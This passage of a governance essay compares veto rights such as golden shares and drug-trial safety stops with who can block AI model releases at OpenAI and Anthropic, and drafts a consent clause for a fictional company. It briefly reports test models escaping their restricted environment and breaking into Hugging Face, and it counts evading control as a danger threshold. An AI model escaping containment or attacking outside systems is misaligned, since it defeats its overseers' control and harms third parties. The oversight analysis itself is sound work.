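| Closing, idling or selling the Granite City plant before 18 June 2027, or any other production site before 18 June 2035 | The dates are exact, but the clause exempts "temporary idling" and events outside the company's control |
| Selling steel, on average over six months, for less than 85% of a published market price | Easily, from its sales records |
| Cutting employees' base salaries before 18 June 2030 | Easily |
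| Reducing or delaying promised investments | Fairly easily, because a schedule lists them |
| Buying an American competitor | Only "material" purchases count |
| Changing where it gets raw materials and steel | Only "material" changes count, and none that US Steel intends to benefit itself or its customers |

The other four items cover amendments to the charter; changes to the company's name, headquarters or legal home; departures from the government's advice on trade cases; and direct aid from the Japanese government.

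The price item shows how precise an operating veto can be. If the published price averages $800 a ton over six months, US Steel's own average price can't be below $680 without consent. The raw materials item is extremely vague, because it is hard to think of a change a company would make without intending to benefit itself.

Unusually, the clause names an individual as the holder. It requires the written consent of Donald J. Trump or his designee while he is president, and of the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time (Spotlight PA, 2025). The White House said that the share belonged to whoever was president, which contradicts the clause. In his November 2025 *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*, Trump (2025) wrote that he held the share. He also named a Commerce Department official to use its powers and appointed another to the board.

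The first reported use of the US Steel golden share came three months after the takeover closed. In September 2025 US Steel told workers at Granite City, in Illinois, that the plant would stop processing steel slabs in November, though they would still get paid. AIST's *Trump Uses 'Golden Share' to Halt U. S. Steel Granite City Shutdown* (2025) reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, warned the company's chief executive that the administration wouldn't allow it. On 19 September US Steel reversed its decision and said it would supply the plant with slabs "indefinitely".

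US Steel might not have needed consent. The Japan Times (2025) reports that the company had described its plan as reducing slab use at a plant it would maintain. It could have argued that a plant with paid staff and working equipment wasn't idle, or that the idling was temporary. No court considered either argument, because the company gave way. The president may not have formally refused consent. According to Transport Topics, the White House said it had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority".

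The threat worked partly because the government had power over US Steel beyond its golden share. The White House's order *Regarding the Proposed Acquisition of United States Steel Corporation* allows the takeover only while the companies comply with a national security agreement. A fight over one plant could therefore have put the purchase at risk, and Argus Media's *Nippon adopts terms for US Steel purchase* (2025) reports its price as $14.1 billion. The government also sets the tariffs on foreign competitors that benefit US Steel. A non-profit with a golden share has no comparable additional powers.

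The golden share gave the workers useful but incomplete protection. Their union, the United Steelworkers, had opposed the takeover because it feared that Nippon would move work to non-union plants. Portside's *United Steelworker Talks Test Reach of Trump 'Golden Share' Deal* (2026) points out that the golden share doesn't prevent this if the plants are in the United States. Alvin Velazquez, a law professor, told Bloomberg Law, which first published the article, that the share gives the union leverage on terms that are hard to bargain over. Because the president can veto moving jobs overseas, the union starts with some protection it would normally have to negotiate for. But Velazquez also called the share "a wild card" in the hands of a president who isn't defined by support for unions. Other labour experts thought the share could make US Steel more hesitant to raise wages, because many of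 the company's decisions now face federal review.

In November 2026 the union reached a new contract with US Steel that included a commitment to spend $4.5 billion on union-represented plants, according to Inside INdiana Business' *United Steelworkers, U.S. Steel reach agreement on labor contract* (2026). The golden share may have helped, but the workers bargained for that commitment themselves and can enforce it without asking the president. The government's veto over closing Granite City expires in June 2027 under the clause as first filed, and until then the president can consent to a closure without the workers' agreement.

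### Stopping a drug trial

Drug companies often develop medicines together, and their contracts have to deal with disagreements much like a dispute over an AI release. Suppose a small company, Alder, has invented a cancer drug, and a large one, Birch, is paying for the trials. A joint steering committee oversees the work, and each company has the same number of members and one vote. If the committee can't agree, the question goes to the two chief executives. If they can't agree either, the contract typically gives one company, in this case Birch, the final say.

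This lets the trials go on when the companies disagree about the dose or the choice of hospitals. But Alder might come to believe that its drug is damaging patients' livers while Birch wants to carry on. Contracts of this kind therefore commonly put limits on the final say:

- Birch can't use it to change the contract or give Alder new obligations.
- Birch can't use it to make Alder break the law or ignore a regulator.
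- Whatever the committee or Birch decides, either company may suspend or stop its part in a trial if it believes in good faith that patients face an unacceptable risk.

The last limit works because it applies despite Birch's final say, just as section 122(18) of the Delaware Code applies despite section 141(a). Birch can overrule Alder on how to run the trial but not on whether it is safe enough to continue, so either company alone can stop it.

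When two companies run a drug trial together, some contracts let only the sponsor, which is legally responsible for the trial, stop it. The other company can withdraw. If the trial combines a drug from each company, withdrawing can also end the trial, because it can't continue without both drugs. Other contracts require the objecting company to explain its concern first, so that its partner can try to fix the problem, for example by lowering the dose or excluding patients with poor liver function.

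The trigger is a belief, which would normally be a problem because a company could claim to believe almost anything. But Alder and Birch share reports of serious side effects, so each can check the other's reasons. Alder also has little to gain from a false alarm, since it would be delaying its own drug. A non-profit that vetoes a model doesn't lose money in that way, so an AI company would have more reason to ask it for evidence.

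Alder also has outside help. In the United States, a sponsor must report unexpected serious side effects that the drug may have caused to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) within fifteen days, or seven if they are fatal or life-threatening. The FDA can halt a trial itself, and a hospital's ethics committee can halt it for the patients there. If Birch ignored Alder's written warning and a patient died, the family's lawyer would seek the warning as evidence.

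Partners seldom fight over these clauses in public, partly because their contracts often send disputes to private arbitration, so it is hard to tell how often one company uses the right against the other's wishes. Safety pauses themselves are routine. In September 2020 Oxford University and AstraZeneca paused trials of their Covid-19 vaccine after a volunteer became seriously ill. The British trials restarted within a week, and the American one in late October. That pause came from an ordinary safety review, not a dispute between the partners. Drug companies tolerate such pauses partly because they know what evidence will end them and who will review it.

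### One share against a sale

Some founders want to make sure nobody, including themselves, can ever sell their company for personal gain. Under steward ownership, the people who run the company keep the votes but give up the right to sell it or take out its profits. One way to stop them from changing their minds later is to give a foundation a golden share.

In 2018, the owners of Ecosia, a Berlin search engine that spends its profits on planting trees and other climate projects, gave the Purpose Foundation a stake with a veto. The foundation, which promotes steward ownership, does not manage Ecosia, but it can block a sale of the company and any attempt to remove the restrictions on profits.

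Officials whose job includes checking the paperwork make this veto harder for the owners to bypass. Ecosia is a German limited company, so selling its shares or changing its articles requires a notary. A change to the articles takes effect only when a court enters it in the public commercial register.

There is no well-known case of the foundation refusing a sale of Ecosia. The veto may deter people from trying, or nobody may have offered the owners enough money to make them want to sell.

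The foundations and trusts behind some much larger companies are a poor guide here. Mission entities control the chocolate maker Hershey and the drug company Novo Nordisk, but *AI corporate governance and Ben & Jerry's risk* notes that those entities exist to earn money for their beneficiaries. They therefore mostly want what other investors want. The Purpose Foundation, by contrast, gets no reward from Ecosia for approving a lucrative sale, so its position is much like that of a safety holder faced with a lucrative release.

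But the foundation's veto covers structural acts that may never happen. Ecosia could launch a new chatbot tomorrow without asking.

### Triggers, seats and enforcement

| Veto | Is the trigger clear? | How secure is the holder? | What happens if the company ignores it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ben & Jerry's independent board | Yes for new products, no for the social mission | The owner changed the eligibility rules and replaced directors | The directors can't sue on the company's behalf |
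| US Steel golden share | Mostly, with some large exceptions | The government owns the share, and its consent is necessary to change the charter | The takeover itself may be at risk |
| Safety stop in a drug collaboration | It depends on a good-faith belief, which both companies can check | Each company has the right as a party to the contract | Regulators and hospitals can step in, and a partner may withhold its drug |
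| Steward-ownership golden share | Yes | The foundation owns its stake and can block changes to its rights | A notary or registrar should refuse to process the act |

A company seems to pay more attention to what it could lose by ignoring a veto than to the veto's exact wording. The veto with the clearest trigger was not the strongest of the four. US Steel backed down within days, even though it had a respectable argument that its plan fell outside the clause. Ben & Jerry's independent directors had an express power over the use of the trademark, but Unilever still transferred the Israeli rights. Four such different cases can't prove much, especially when the president of the United States holds one of the vetoes.

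The holder's position made a bigger difference. Ben & Jerry's directors sat on the board of a company that somebody else owned, and their charity depended on the owner's money. By contrast, the Purpose Foundation owns its stake, and Alder can sue Birch without anyone's permission because it signed the contract itself. An AI safety board whose members serve under the company's bylaws would be in a position more like that of the Ben & Jerry's directors, however extensive its powers. The AI company Tern could give a non-profit its own share, contract and funding for lawyers without requiring a new kind of law.

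Enforcement is harder to copy. A model release is much more like launching a new ice cream flavour than running a drug trial or selling a German company, because Tern can publish a file without a notary or anything from the non-profit. The non-profit would therefore depend on getting an injunction in time.

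## Who can now block a model release at OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies?

OpenAI's nonprofit has a safety committee that can halt the company's model releases. Nobody else at a leading AI company appears to have a consent right this broad. Anthropic's trust elects most of the directors and gets advance notice of some actions, but it cannot itself block a release. The known rights of investors and cloud partners mostly concern money and ownership.

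| Holder | What the right covers | Kind of right | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Safety and security decisions | Consent, plus a power to order safety measures | Yes |
| OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit | Six corporate acts, such as selling the company | Consent | No |
| OpenAI Foundation | The company's board | Appointment | Indirectly, by replacing directors |
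| California's attorney general | Four corporate changes, and changes to the committee's authority | Notice | No |
| Microsoft–OpenAI Deployment Safety Board | Models above agreed thresholds | Joint review, perhaps consent | In principle, but one launch went ahead without it |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model | Notice | No |
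| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Most of the company's board | Appointment | Only if the directors it elects agree |
| Amazon and Google, as Anthropic stockholders | Votes that the law requires | Almost none | No |

### OpenAI's committee on paper

In December 2023, a month after OpenAI's directors briefly fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, the company announced that its board could hold back a model even if management thought it was safe (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Says Board Can Overrule CEO on Safety of New AI Releases*, 2023). OpenAI wrote this rule itself and could have changed it.

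In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. The nonprofit that had controlled the business, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept special Class N shares that let it appoint and remove the directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware could have objected to the change, and they set conditions for not doing so.

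Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit. The nonprofit and the company must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions relating to safety and security. The committee can also require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it, so it doesn't have to prove that a model failed a test. It can also order a repair, which Kestrel's fund could only ask for in return for its signature.

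The nonprofit has a more conventional list of consent rights too. The company needs its written approval to:

- change the company's governance guidelines;
- change its mission;
- sell the company or its material assets;
- issue more Class N stock;
- create other stock that votes on directors, with an exception for some Class B stock;
- change the charter or bylaws in a way that disproportionately harms the Class N holder.

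The last item covers changes made "by way of merger or otherwise", much like the phrase that decided the Avatex case. No item on the list mentions a release, so the committee's veto depends on the separate contract.

The charter also requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. Suppose a new model would earn OpenAI $1 billion in its first month, but tests suggest that it could help someone shut down a power grid. OpenAI's directors couldn't consider that revenue when deciding whether to release the model, whereas a director of an ordinary company would have to justify giving it up. The rule protects directors who refuse a release, but it doesn't give anyone outside the company's board a vote.

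### How secure the committee is

The nonprofit is a stockholder, so section 122(18) of the Delaware Code should allow the contract. It is harder to say who could take away the committee's power.

That power comes partly from a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. The board could presumably pass another, but a resolution that removed the power to halt releases would break the memorandum. OpenAI can't end the memorandum without the attorney general's written consent, and disputes about it go to a court in San Francisco. The independent directors of Ben & Jerry's had no public official who could enforce their owner's promises.

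The attorney general's own rights are weaker than this may suggest. He gets 21 days' notice before the nonprofit consents to a change of control, a change to the company's mission or a material cut in the Class N rights, and before either headquarters leaves California. He also gets advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority, with no set number of days. Neither requirement covers model releases, so the state might not learn of one until it is public. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) likewise describes advance notice of significant changes in governance.

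OpenAI could also ask to renegotiate. One person Fortune (2026) interviewed said he wouldn't be surprised if it did so if its structure made it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price.

The public can't read the most important document, the contract that is supposed to contain the approval right. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by critics of the deal, called the outcome a substantial improvement on OpenAI's first proposal, partly because of the power to halt releases. A year later, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI still hadn't published the contract. Outsiders therefore don't know how it defines "safety and security", or whether it would survive a stock market listing. The attorney general should know, because the memorandum entitles him to a copy.

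### Nine of eleven directors

Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the committee. He sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's, though he can observe all of the company's board and committee meetings and receives the information its directors regularly get. When OpenAI made the committee independent of management in September 2024, it named three other members: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, a former Sony executive.

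According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year, the nonprofit has eleven directors, nine of whom also sit on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. OpenAI appointed Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the memorandum's deadline for adding a second director who serves only the nonprofit. Not For Private Gain points out that two directors who joined both boards in July, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers.

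If the committee refuses a release, most of the people who could replace its members or rewrite its resolution are also directors of the company that wants the release. The nonprofit also owns a stake in that company worth close to $200 billion. The memorandum addresses this with annual training that reminds directors on both boards that their duties are to the mission. The training may help a director who is confused about her duties, but it won't do much to change the mind of one who thinks the model is safe enough.

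*OpenAI Report Card* concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. That is fair given the numbers, but two independent directors can matter a good deal if one of them runs the safety committee.

### What the committee has done so far

Most of the evidence comes from the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. (The jury sided with Altman, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026), and Musk said he would appeal.) Kolter testified in May that the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models". At other times it had asked for more data before its final review, which also delayed the release. He said nobody had pushed back.

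Kolter's account is better evidence than exists for most vetoes, because the committee has used its power and the company complied without a lawsuit. But nobody has published which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what changed in the meantime. His account would fit either a two-day wait for a missing test report or a two-month wait for new safeguards. The lack of pushback is also hard to interpret, since management might respect the committee, or the committee might have asked only for delays that management didn't mind.

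The delays caused by requests for data suggest that a veto holder can slow a release by asking good questions, because the company can't get approval until it answers them. But someone has to think of the questions, and the committee's members are part-time directors. In the same testimony, reported by Lopatto and Field (2026), Kolter said about 200 people work on safety at OpenAI. They work for the company whose models the committee reviews. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit has its own staff to help with this oversight.

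Under the memorandum, the company must give OpenAI's nonprofit reasonable access to staff, research and models free of charge, and if the two disagree about what is reasonable, the nonprofit's board decides. Few holders of a consent right have such generous terms. But it isn't clear that the nonprofit sees itself as an overseer. When Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, was asked at the trial whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, he replied that it was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that ensures safety.

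Robert Bartlett, a Stanford law professor, told Route Fifty that OpenAI's deal with California envisioned a "pretty active role" for the committee (*OpenAI just cut a deal with California*, 2025). Two formal delays might count as active, but it would help to know how many models the committee reviewed.

### The safety board that Microsoft shared

Microsoft, which supplied most of OpenAI's early investment, once had something closer to a partner's veto. In 2021 the two companies set up a joint Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft described in a 2023 paper for the British government's AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability thresholds, and a model that crossed one went to the board before its first release or before either company built it into a product. Staff documented the risks they had found and the tests they had run. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4.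 Microsoft then separately reviewed the safety of its own products.

Microsoft described the board's role as a review and did not explain what would happen if it and OpenAI disagreed. If both had to approve a release, each had a veto, as two 50% partners do; otherwise, the board gave them only a right to be consulted. The later complaints make sense only if people at OpenAI expected models to need the board's approval before launch.

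Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified at the Musk trial that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India before the board reviewed it. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, this was one of the warning signs that led OpenAI's directors to fire Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days.

According to Keach Hagey's book *The Optimist* (2025), Altman told OpenAI's directors during the same period that the joint board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, asked for proof and found that the joint board had approved only one.

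In the Indian case, Microsoft skipped the review even though it was one of the two companies that ran it. It was trying to improve its search engine and catch up with its rival, Google. A commercial partner may have the technical staff that a nonprofit lacks, but it usually also wants the product released.

The directors' other difficulty was that they learned of the launch afterwards, too late for a restraining order.

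The board also had no settled tests to apply. In a deposition played at the trial, Toner compared building AI models to alchemy and said the methods of OpenAI's safety board became "somewhat less slapdash" over time (Lopatto, 2026). A consent right can make a company wait for a decision, but whoever holds the right still needs a way to judge whether the model should be released.

### Anthropic's right to be told

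Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust owns the company's only share of Class T stock, which lets it elect and remove a majority of the directors. The share carries no other vote on matters that go to stockholders generally, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

The stock also carries notice rights, which Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* calls "protective provisions", although venture investors use that term for vetoes. Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023), who advised Anthropic on the design, describe in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* a right to advance notice of key board actions that may materially affect the business or its organisation. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, before its planned stock market listing. Anthropic must notify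 the trust before it transfers a sufficiently capable model and before a majority of its shares changes hands.

An ordinary release may not count as a transfer. Giving another company a copy of a model's weights plainly would, but Anthropic normally keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. It could argue that this transfers nothing and that it therefore owes the trust no notice.

The trust can also get little notice. AI Lab Watch's *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* found that an earlier version of the charter required five calendar days' notice before a sale or transfer of stock with at least half the votes. If notice arrived on a Thursday evening, the trust would have three working days before the period ended on Tuesday.

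The trust could use those days to call the directors it had elected. In early October 2026, according to loops, the board had seven seats and the trust had filled only three of its four. Suppose those three directors wanted to stop a release and the other three wanted it to go ahead. The charter lets the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he has a conflict of interest, so he would decide. With the fourth seat filled, the trust's directors could win by four votes to three. They would first have to take the decision away from management, and the trust can't simply tell them how to vote.

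According to Morley and colleagues, the trustees can request any information reasonably appropriate to the trust's purpose, though Anthropic may withhold some, such as confidential customer data. A trustee worried about a model could therefore ask for the test results without waiting for a formal notice. The current trustees would probably need help interpreting those results. Four of the trust's five seats are filled, by a charity executive, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

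Anthropic's investors once had a stronger say over some board decisions than the trust did. Under earlier charters, the board could approve certain matters only with the vote of the director elected by preferred stockholders or the votes of 61% of all directors. The board had five directors at the time, and the trust was due to elect three of them, or 60%, so the trust's directors would have fallen just short of approving those matters alone. A private agreement listed the matters, so it isn't clear whether they included model releases. The September 2026 charter no longer contains this rule.

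### Who can override the trust

The trust's lawyers included what they call a failsafe, which lets a large enough majority of stockholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. In the charter that AI Lab Watch read, the threshold for changing the trust's rights in the charter rose in November 2025 to either 85% of the votes or approval by holders of 75% of the founders' common stock, half of the Series A preferred stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock. Three quarters of the board also had to agree, so directors elected by the trust could have blocked the change.

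That protected the charter but not necessarily the trust, which has its own founding agreement. The September 2026 charter has no mechanism for other stockholders to override the trust, according to loops, who inferred that the mechanism must be in the trust agreement. The trust does have one real veto, because its Class T share can't be converted to ordinary stock without its consent.

Anthropic published the trust agreement on 26 October 2026 with its filing to go public (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely and concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

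In the listing, the founders get a single Class F share that carries 50.1% of the vote on most matters. Employees get Class E stock, which carries a vote only on certain matters, and they lose it if they leave for a rival. The public's shares can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote.

This probably makes the trust safer from outside investors, because someone who bought every publicly traded share still couldn't outvote the founders. But the trust exists to check Anthropic's management, and the people who can now overrule it work at Anthropic. They may well care more about safety than a pension fund does, but they also wrote the code, own stock and want the model to launch.

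A release doesn't require the trust's consent, so no one would need to overrule the trust to proceed with one. Some people want to turn the trust's notice rights into consent rights, which would make it much more important who can override it.

### Investors and cloud partners

Training a large model costs so much that AI developers depend on a few cloud companies for both money and computers. In January 2025 the staff of the US Federal Trade Commission published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had received equity, some rights to share revenue, and consultation, control and exclusivity rights that varied from deal to deal.

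Control rights can go further than consultation, but the known examples look like ordinary investor protections and don't amount to a veto over a model. Michael Wetter, who led corporate development at Microsoft, testified at the Musk trial about the company's rights in OpenAI. According to Lopatto and Field, Microsoft had to approve some transactions but never had a board majority, even though it had supplied more than 90% of the initial investment. All the limited partners, the investors in OpenAI's business, had rights over major decisions.

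Amazon and Google have less formal power at Anthropic. Their Class N stock has no votes except where the law requires them. (OpenAI also uses the name Class N, confusingly, for the stock that lets its nonprofit choose the company's board.)

Investors could still influence a release through money. According to Rijo, Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, although the targets are blacked out in the public copies of the contracts. If Anthropic had to earn a certain amount by the end of June to receive the next $5 billion, and its safety staff wanted to hold a new model back until August, its managers could work out what the delay might cost without Google saying anything. A release veto would have to hold even when a delay could put funding at risk.

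At AI companies owned by a larger business, such as Alphabet's Google DeepMind and xAI, which SpaceX bought in 2026, management normally decides whether to release a model. Microsoft's 2023 paper describes a council for hard decisions about its AI products, led by the company's president and chief technology officer. Such a council can stop a launch, but its members work for the company and can change the council's rules.

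### Models held back in 2026

Companies did hold back or restrict powerful models in 2026. The best-known decisions appear to have come from management.

In April Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations because of its hacking ability, so that those organisations could use it to secure their software (Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, 2026). Anthropic made that decision itself. The trust had no power to require the restriction or to prevent Anthropic from lifting it, though its notice rights might have applied if Anthropic had handed over the weights. In June Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

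According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI paused some training and testing of a model called Astra over the summer, when it approached the "critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's Preparedness Framework. The framework is OpenAI's rules for deciding when a model is safe to release. It contained no safeguards for models at the critical level, so OpenAI had promised to update it before any model reached that level. OpenAI then classed Astra as critical without having made the update. On 18 August it announced that it would adopt new safeguards and slow its training in the meantime, and on 28 August it restarted its largest training run. It has since released Astra models to the public.

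OpenAI announced these steps in the company's name, and it isn't publicly known whether the Safety and Security Committee asked for the pause, approved the restart or set any conditions for the release. The framework, which OpenAI last updated in April 2025, doesn't mention the committee's power to halt a model. Kolter's two formal delays remain the only confirmed cases in which a body outside management used its own authority to hold up a release at either company.

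A company can still run a model it holds back from release, and unreleased models caused one of the year's worst incidents. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents took part. On 27 June, OpenAI's security staff had linked suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". After agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company repaired it and resumed testing three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise its own models were responsible for the attack. California's attorney general is investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*.

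A veto over releases alone would not have applied to any of those decisions, because OpenAI wasn't releasing anything. The committee's remit also covers model development, so it could have ordered the tests to stop if it had known about them. Kolter receives what the company's directors receive, but Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes.

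## How would a consent clause for model releases be drafted?

The contract behind OpenAI's safety committee is private, so other companies can't copy it. But Variant, an investment fund, published advice in June 2026 for founders who want to give someone a real veto.

Variant recommends that a company start with a mission specific enough for a court to tell whether the company has followed it. For instance, the company could promise to release frontier models only after a named safety evaluation, or to keep a defined class of capability out of its products. A promise to "advance human well-being" is too vague, because no fact could show that the company had broken it. Variant also recommends giving a body outside management the power to block particular acts, such as a release above a defined risk threshold. It rejects a right to be consulted as too weak, since the board can listen and go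 ahead anyway. The veto should have its own class of stock, and the company should be unable to remove the people who hold the veto. The body that controls the mission should have little or no financial stake.

Variant suggests phasing these protections in. Founders start with a charter that requires a larger vote to change the mission. They give up almost nothing by doing this. The veto starts at a later milestone, such as a funding round that sets the company's value, a capability threshold or a stock market listing. Few companies have taken even the first step. Variant cites a 2024 study of all nineteen public benefit corporations then trading on American markets, in which only four required a larger vote to weaken the mission.

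Variant invests in companies, and it admits that each of these controls can make a company harder to finance. Its advice on phasing deserves some suspicion because a veto that starts later preserves early investors' influence for longer. Also, if the veto starts only when a model crosses a capability threshold, the company has to set up the whole arrangement while a dangerous model is waiting for release.

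Tern, the fictional Delaware AI company, could follow most of this advice but give the non-profit its share from the start. The clause below is a plain-English illustration, and a real one would define more terms.

### A first draft

> 1. Tern has one share of Class S stock, which the non-profit owns. The share carries no dividend and no vote on directors. Tern may not issue more Class S stock, buy the share back or convert it.
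> 2. Tern must not approve or carry out the release of a new model without the non-profit's written consent, unless the laboratory has found that the model is below the danger level. Releasing a model means making it available to a third party.
> 3. A model is at the danger level if it can seriously help an untrained person to make a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, carry out a damaging cyberattack without human direction, or evade Tern's control.
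> 4. Tern must give the non-profit the same evidence about the model that Tern's own risk staff have, including access to the model.
> 5. The non-profit may refuse consent only if it believes in good faith that the release would create a serious risk of one of the harms in clause 3, despite Tern's safeguards. It must give written reasons and may not take anything of value for its consent.
> 6. The non-profit must answer within 30 days of receiving the evidence, or within 60 if it tells Tern that it needs more tests. Failure to answer in time counts as refusal.
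> 7. Tern may release an urgent security fix without consent if it tells the non-profit within 24 hours.
> 8. Either side may ask the named expert whether the evidence is complete, whether the laboratory followed its test plan, or whether a change is an urgent security fix. The expert must answer within ten days.
> 9. Nobody may change or remove these terms, by amendment, merger, conversion or any other means, without the non-profit's written consent.
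> 10. Tern may not merge, or transfer its models or most of the staff who build them, unless the company that ends up with them adopts these terms. The Class S share survives any public offering.
> 11. Tern's systems must not be able to release a model without a digital key that only the non-profit holds.

Most of this belongs in Tern's charter. The details of the evidence and the key would go in a contract between Tern and the non-profit, because engineers will want to change them without a stockholder vote.

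### The share and the act it covers

The draft gives the veto to the non-profit rather than to Tern's venture fund. The fund already has money for lawyers and testers, but it would profit from a release. The contract would have Tern pay the non-profit a fixed yearly sum, whatever the non-profit decides.

The name "Class S" is deliberate, because NVCA's drafters warn that courts generally treat common stock with "Class" in its name as a separate class rather than a series within one. Under section 242 of the Delaware Code, a series, unlike a class, votes separately only on changes that harm it in particular.

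The non-profit needs someone to sign on its behalf. When Trump named two officials to act for him under the US Steel golden share, their appointments were to last only while they worked for the government, unless he directed otherwise. The non-profit could name a signatory and a deputy on similar terms, so that either would automatically lose the role on taking a job at an AI company.

The draft takes its definition of "release" from SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier AI. The law defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). This definition includes private sales, which Tern could make without asking the non-profit if the draft covered only a "public launch". The draft is limited to new models because a clause covering "any change to a model" would require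 Tern to send the non-profit a request for every weekly update.

### Three possible triggers

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple rule that compares a quantity with a fixed value. A useful threshold has to compromise between what matters and what people can measure. Tern could base its trigger on the amount of compute used to train the model, on what the model can do, or on Tern's own risk framework.

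Training compute is the easiest to check. Before training starts, Tern knows roughly how many calculations a model will take, and an outsider can inspect the records afterwards. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. New York's RAISE Act uses the same figure and, like SB 53, counts later fine-tuning towards it, according to Davis Polk. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026).

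A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have missed most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of them took less compute than that to train, including some that advanced the frontier. According to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes the later stages of training, so leaving those out doesn't explain why it is below the threshold. Vladimir Nesov replied to that post that the strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more. The threshold might therefore have caught the models that worried people most, but nobody outside Anthropic could have relied on it.

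A lower compute threshold would help only for a while. Nesov considers a case in which Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and newer methods have since cut the requirement to a third. A developer could then match Fable 5 with about 10^26 operations, and one more small improvement would put an equally capable model below the threshold.

A developer can also use less computing for training and more each time the model answers a question. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10^26 training operations in a model that answers in one pass might take only 10^24 in a model that makes repeated attempts. None of the legal thresholds the paper reviews counts this extra computing.

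Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model compresses text after the first stage of training. But as Kaplan explains, this measure doesn't depend on the second stage, in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A consent clause triggered by pretraining loss alone would miss a danger that appeared only in the second stage.

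Measured capability is closer to what the non-profit cares about, but capability is hard to measure. METR, a research group that tests AI models, reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) that the abilities models need for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

Using Tern's own framework would be convenient, because its staff have already defined their danger thresholds and how to test for them, but Tern can rewrite it. SB 53 requires large developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. After a "material modification", Tern has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons, and the law doesn't define the term, as DLA Piper (2025) points out. Tern could arguably raise a threshold, release a model the next day and publish its reasons weeks later. Variant quotes a line in OpenAI's framework that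 lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

Delaware law creates a further problem for a trigger based on Tern's framework. In Seavitt v. N-Able (2024), the Court of Chancery struck down charter terms that were "subject to" a private stockholder agreement. A charter can depend on an outside fact, but it can't import a set of rules from a private document (Jenkins, 2024, *What are "Facts Ascertainable" Outside of a Corporate Charter?*). Otherwise the parties could change the charter by changing their document, without a vote of the other stockholders. The court left open whether a charter may refer to a public rule that private parties can't change (Stark, 2024, *Corporate Charters May Not Incorporate Substantive Provisions of Other Agreements by Reference*). Tern's framework is public, but Tern can change it, so a reference to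 it in the charter would be risky.

Suppose Tern has a large translation model, a smaller model that is good at hacking, and a version of the smaller model that runs for far longer on each task.

| Tern's model | Trained with more than 10^26 operations? | At the danger level in tests? | Above the threshold in Tern's framework? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation model, 2 × 10^26 operations | Yes, so Tern needs consent for a harmless model | No | No |
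| Hacking model, 6 × 10^25 operations | No | Yes, if the tests are good enough | Yes, unless Tern has raised the threshold |
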